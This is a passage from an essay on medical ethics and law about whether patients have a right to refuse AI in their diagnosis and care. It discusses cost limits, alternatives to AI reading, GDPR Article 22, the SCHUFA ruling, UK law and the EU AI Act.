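Hatherley also objects that hospitals would have to run parallel systems. As machine learning becomes part of X-ray machines, MRI scanners and electrocardiographs, a hospital could satisfy the strong version of the right only by keeping a second set of equipment without machine learning, which would take resources from other care. Hatherley thinks Ploug and Holm's fallback, a right to demand less AI, severely weakens the rationale for the strong version.

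De Miguel Beriain mostly concedes the objection by limiting the right. A patient cannot insist on a second scanner if it costs too much. But his argument, unlike Ploug and Holm's, never required an unlimited right, and he can accept this limit while still defending the patient's right to have a human read the scan.

The concession fits less easily with a view that rests on pluralism. In the scan example, every refusal adds €40, so the right is easiest to honour when few people use it. But a second scanner costs roughly the same to keep whether one patient asks for it or 300 do, so the cost per patient is highest when only one asks. If the hospital looks at cost per patient, a member of a tiny religious minority will have the weakest claim to the scanner, although small minorities most need the protection of pluralism.

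### A right without an alternative

A critic from the other side could say that the limits leave patients with too little. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a right to refuse "is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists", and wants patients to have access to one wherever this is legally and clinically feasible. Yu would make exceptions for life-threatening emergencies, in which a long discussion could delay treatment, and special arrangements for patients who cannot decide for themselves. De Miguel Beriain could add both to his list of limits, since he says there are at least three. But Yu also warns against assuming that clinical safety automatically overrides autonomy, and thinks that protection for patients should increase with an AI system's authority and the harm it could do.

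Some respondents to the pilot survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* made a similar point. Helen Smith and Jonathan Ives, of the University of Bristol, ran the online survey for a month in 2024 to find out what ethical guidance health professionals need for using AI. They recruited through social media and existing networks, and 42 people responded, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals. Respondents rated 15 proposed pieces of guidance, one of which was that patients with capacity can reject AI in their care. Eighteen called this essential and nine important, while two thought it unimportant and five did not know. Far more respondents, 38, called it essential to take an AI system out of service when it was suspected of posing a risk that nobody could mitigate.

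The sample was small and self-selected, so these numbers are weak evidence of public opinion. The written comments are more useful. One respondent thought patients could exercise the right only if they had a "suitable equally available option". Another asked what would happen to patients who refused: "No treatment?"

The respondent's standard, "equally available", is more demanding than Yu's "clinically reasonable". A separate, slower queue for human readings might meet Yu's standard for patients who can safely wait, but it would not meet the respondent's. De Miguel Beriain's limits guarantee neither standard, because under them a hospital need not provide the alternative when it costs too much.

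But the hospital strongly influences what the alternative costs. As its radiologists lose practice, the €60 reading may come to cost €600, and the cost limit would then rule out almost every refusal. To prevent this, de Miguel Beriain would need to apply his limit when the hospital buys the AI system, and include in the price the cost of keeping some human readers in practice.

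## Does European law give patients this right?

European law gives patients no general right to refuse AI. The closest provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions, whether or not they have a good reason for objecting. Samuel could therefore rely on it as easily as Elena, which is how de Miguel Beriain thinks a right to refuse AI should work, but both want more than it offers.

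### An AI that diagnoses alone

Suppose software reads the chest scan of the woman with the cough, finds nothing wrong and sends her the result before any doctor has looked. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision about her that is based solely on automated processing of her data and has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. Van Kolfschooten argues that a fully automated diagnosis would probably meet all these conditions. The result is a decision, no human took part in it, and her further treatment depends on it. This holds whether or not the result is right, because a correct diagnosis can change a patient's life as much as a mistaken one.

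The hospital could not avoid the rule by having a receptionist approve the letter. According to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, human involvement has to be "meaningful". The person must be competent to assess the result and able to change it.

Article 22 has three exceptions. A computer may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the patient, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. When a hospital relies on a contract or on consent, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

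Even where one of the exceptions holds, the decision may be based on health data only if the patient has explicitly consented to their use or the law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. The hospital's need for the data to treat her is not enough, although it is a common legal basis for other uses of medical records.

Whether she can refuse therefore depends on the hospital's legal basis. If the hospital relies on consent, she can prevent the automated diagnosis by withholding hers. But if a national law authorised automated readings in the public interest, perhaps to clear a dangerous backlog of scans, she might not be able to refuse.

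Refusing might not get her a radiologist either. Van Kolfschooten points out that informed consent in health law requires access to alternative treatment, but consent under the GDPR does not. The right to human intervention is no substitute, because it lets a patient ask a person to review a decision only after the software has made it. Such a review would not resolve Samuel's objection to a machine judging his body.

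### An AI that advises a doctor

Read literally, Article 22 does not apply to decision-support systems, because the doctor's decision is not "solely" automated. A ruling on credit scores has made this less certain.

The company SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that the score could itself be a decision under Article 22, even though the bank makes the final decision on the loan. The Court relied on evidence that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had argued that a narrower reading would deprive people of information about how the score was produced, since the GDPR grants that information only for automated decisions.

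If the same reasoning applies in medicine, the software's classification of a scan as clear, made without human help, could itself be the decision. The radiologist who looks at the scan afterwards would be in the position of the bank. Whether the classification counts as the decision would then depend on how strongly the radiologist's diagnosis relies on it, and van Kolfschooten thinks this probably has to be settled case by case. She also notes that the ruling adds little on what counts as meaningful human involvement, because nobody doubted that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.

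Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, describe a study of how far radiologists follow AI when reading mammograms. When the system suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to below 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists relied on the system rather like the bank relied on the credit score. If a court applied the SCHUFA test strictly, a patient's rights could therefore depend on how experienced the radiologist was.

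That would make some sense if the purpose were to protect patients from unchecked errors, but it would not address Elena's fear of monopoly. Even on a generous reading, Article 22 supports only something like the weak version of the right. The strong version, which covers any involvement of AI, would need another legal basis.

### De Miguel Beriain on the limits of Article 22

De Miguel Beriain examined Article 22 before the SCHUFA ruling in *Machine learning in the EU health care context* (2020), written with Begoña Sanz, who researches ageing, and Guillermo Lazcoz, then a doctoral student working on the ethics and law of AI. They argue that medicine is becoming a "physician-computer-patient relationship", and that inappropriate use of machine learning could seriously weaken patients' right to informed consent or lead to discrimination based on their personal circumstances. They think the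 traditional principles of medical law cannot deal with these problems, and they call the right in Article 22 "adequate but not sufficient".

They want further regulation and new actors such as Health Information Counsellors. The abstract does not describe the counsellors' duties, but the name suggests that they would help patients understand how their health information is used. A counsellor could help Elena find out whether her hospital really depends on one supplier, but would help Samuel less, because he needs a radiologist more than an explanation.

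If Article 22 is too narrow, a right to refuse any involvement of AI would be one way to extend it to systems that advise doctors. De Miguel Beriain would limit that right where honouring a refusal would harm the patient, cost too much, or leave others with inadequate care. These limits differ from Article 22's exceptions, which concern the legal basis for an automated decision. A legislature that adopted his position would have to write the limits into law and decide how much cost is too much.

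### Could courts read more into Article 22?

Van Kolfschooten finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe, whose human rights court decided the Pindo Mulla case, explicitly recognises a patient's right against automated medical decisions. She also thinks it would be hard to derive one from existing patients' rights. For example, an exception to medical confidentiality lets a doctor discuss a patient with the rest of the treatment team without telling the patient, and it may also cover sharing the patient's information with an AI tool.

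She therefore proposes a "health-conformant reading" of Article 22, which interprets it in light of the ethical values behind patients' rights. She wants conditional rights and safeguards suited to health care, not a blanket ban on automated decisions in medicine. Applied to consent, her approach would presumably require hospitals to tell patients about alternatives and give them access to one, as health law does. She also suggests building patients' rights into the technology. For example, an AI insulin system could record the reasons for a dose and let the patient ask for more information.

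Her reading would strengthen Article 22 where it applies, but she accepts that patients often cannot find out whether a decision was automated. The word "solely" also limits how broadly a court could interpret the article. A court could decide that a radiologist who approves every output adds nothing meaningful, but it could hardly call a diagnosis "solely" automated if the radiologist had examined the scan thoroughly and reached an independent view.

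In *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (2024), van Kolfschooten proposes a new right that would cover such cases. Under certain circumstances, patients could refuse care based on AI advice as well as fully automated care, and would have access to a "non- or less-automated" alternative. She cites Ploug and Holm for this, not de Miguel Beriain. Article 22 provides no such alternative, although a "less-automated" one might still involve AI in Samuel's care. The EU would also have to find a way to legislate, because its member states are mainly responsible for organising health care.

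The wording of Article 22 could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had adopted its own position, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

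### Refusing AI analysis in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* draws on workshops with 31 people, including software developers, pathologists and patient representatives. They discussed a test for early signs of oesophageal cancer. The patient swallows a sponge on a string, which collects cells as a clinician pulls it back up. An AI system then helps analyse slides of those cells.

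The patient can certainly refuse to swallow the sponge. The article is not entirely consistent on whether she can swallow it but refuse the AI analysis. It calls the law unclear, then finds no reason why the right to refuse treatment should not cover an objection to AI reading the slides. But English common law gives her no right to choose how a laboratory processes her samples, so she may be able to stop the AI analysis but not insist that a pathologist read the slides instead.

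A fully automated diagnosis would be different, because a statutory right to human review would take priority over the common law. One workshop participant thought this right conflicted with a health service that is "not designed for choice". Britain has since replaced its Article 22 with several new articles. One of them, Article 22B, still restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone using health data. Such decisions require either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. An AI system that only helps a pathologist would probably fall outside this rule too.

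### A right to be told

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives patients few rights they can invoke. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* finds that it emphasises obligations instead of creating new rights, though people can complain about infringements. The Act does contain a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but van Kolfschooten notes that this right doesn't cover decisions made with AI medical devices.

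Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required disclosure when a person interacts directly with an AI system. If a chatbot asks the woman about her cough, she must be able to tell that it is a chatbot. Software that reads her scan does not interact with her directly, so this duty does not apply to it.

That software would normally count as high-risk under the Act, but the duties for high-risk systems have been delayed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval of the amending law in June. Santangelo and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and 2 August 2028 for AI-enabled medical devices. Hospitals will then have to monitor how these systems work, assign competent staff to oversee them, and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. This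 partly resembles the weak version of the right, since it puts a human in a position to check the AI. But the hospital has this duty whatever the patient wants, and overseeing a system need not mean checking every scan.

According to Santangelo and colleagues, Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 requires that patients be told whenever AI is used in their care. An Italian hospital would therefore have to tell the woman about the software that reads her scan, even though the AI Act's disclosure duty does not require it to.

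Telling a patient about the AI does not oblige the hospital to find another reader for her scan. Santangelo and colleagues treat refusal separately, as a matter of good practice. They recommend that clinicians respect it when there is a clinically reasonable alternative, that patients be able to request a human-only assessment, and that nobody penalise them for declining AI. Disclosure still matters, because a patient can't object to software she doesn't know about. But Yu warns that patients may not understand what a hospital discloses. Even a patient who does understand may have no alternative except to go without the scan.

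### The rights Ploug and his co-authors want

Ploug, Holm and three co-authors argue in a 2025 commentary that regulating AI according to its risks leaves patients without enough protection. They call for rights to an explanation, to consent and to a second opinion. The Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* summarises their criticism that the AI Act overlooks differences in what patients want, the long-term effects of AI on the health system, and patients' lack of power in the regulatory process. Samuel's objection falls under the first of these and Elena's under the second. Both objections could still apply to a system that passed every safety test.

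They also call for a right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent. This might protect someone if a program had searched their public social media posts for signs of depression. The right to give or withdraw consent would help Samuel more than Article 22 does if it applied even when a doctor had checked the output. The summary also mentions no test of rational concern. But the right does not include a duty to provide human-only care, so a patient who withdrew consent could still be left without a diagnosis.
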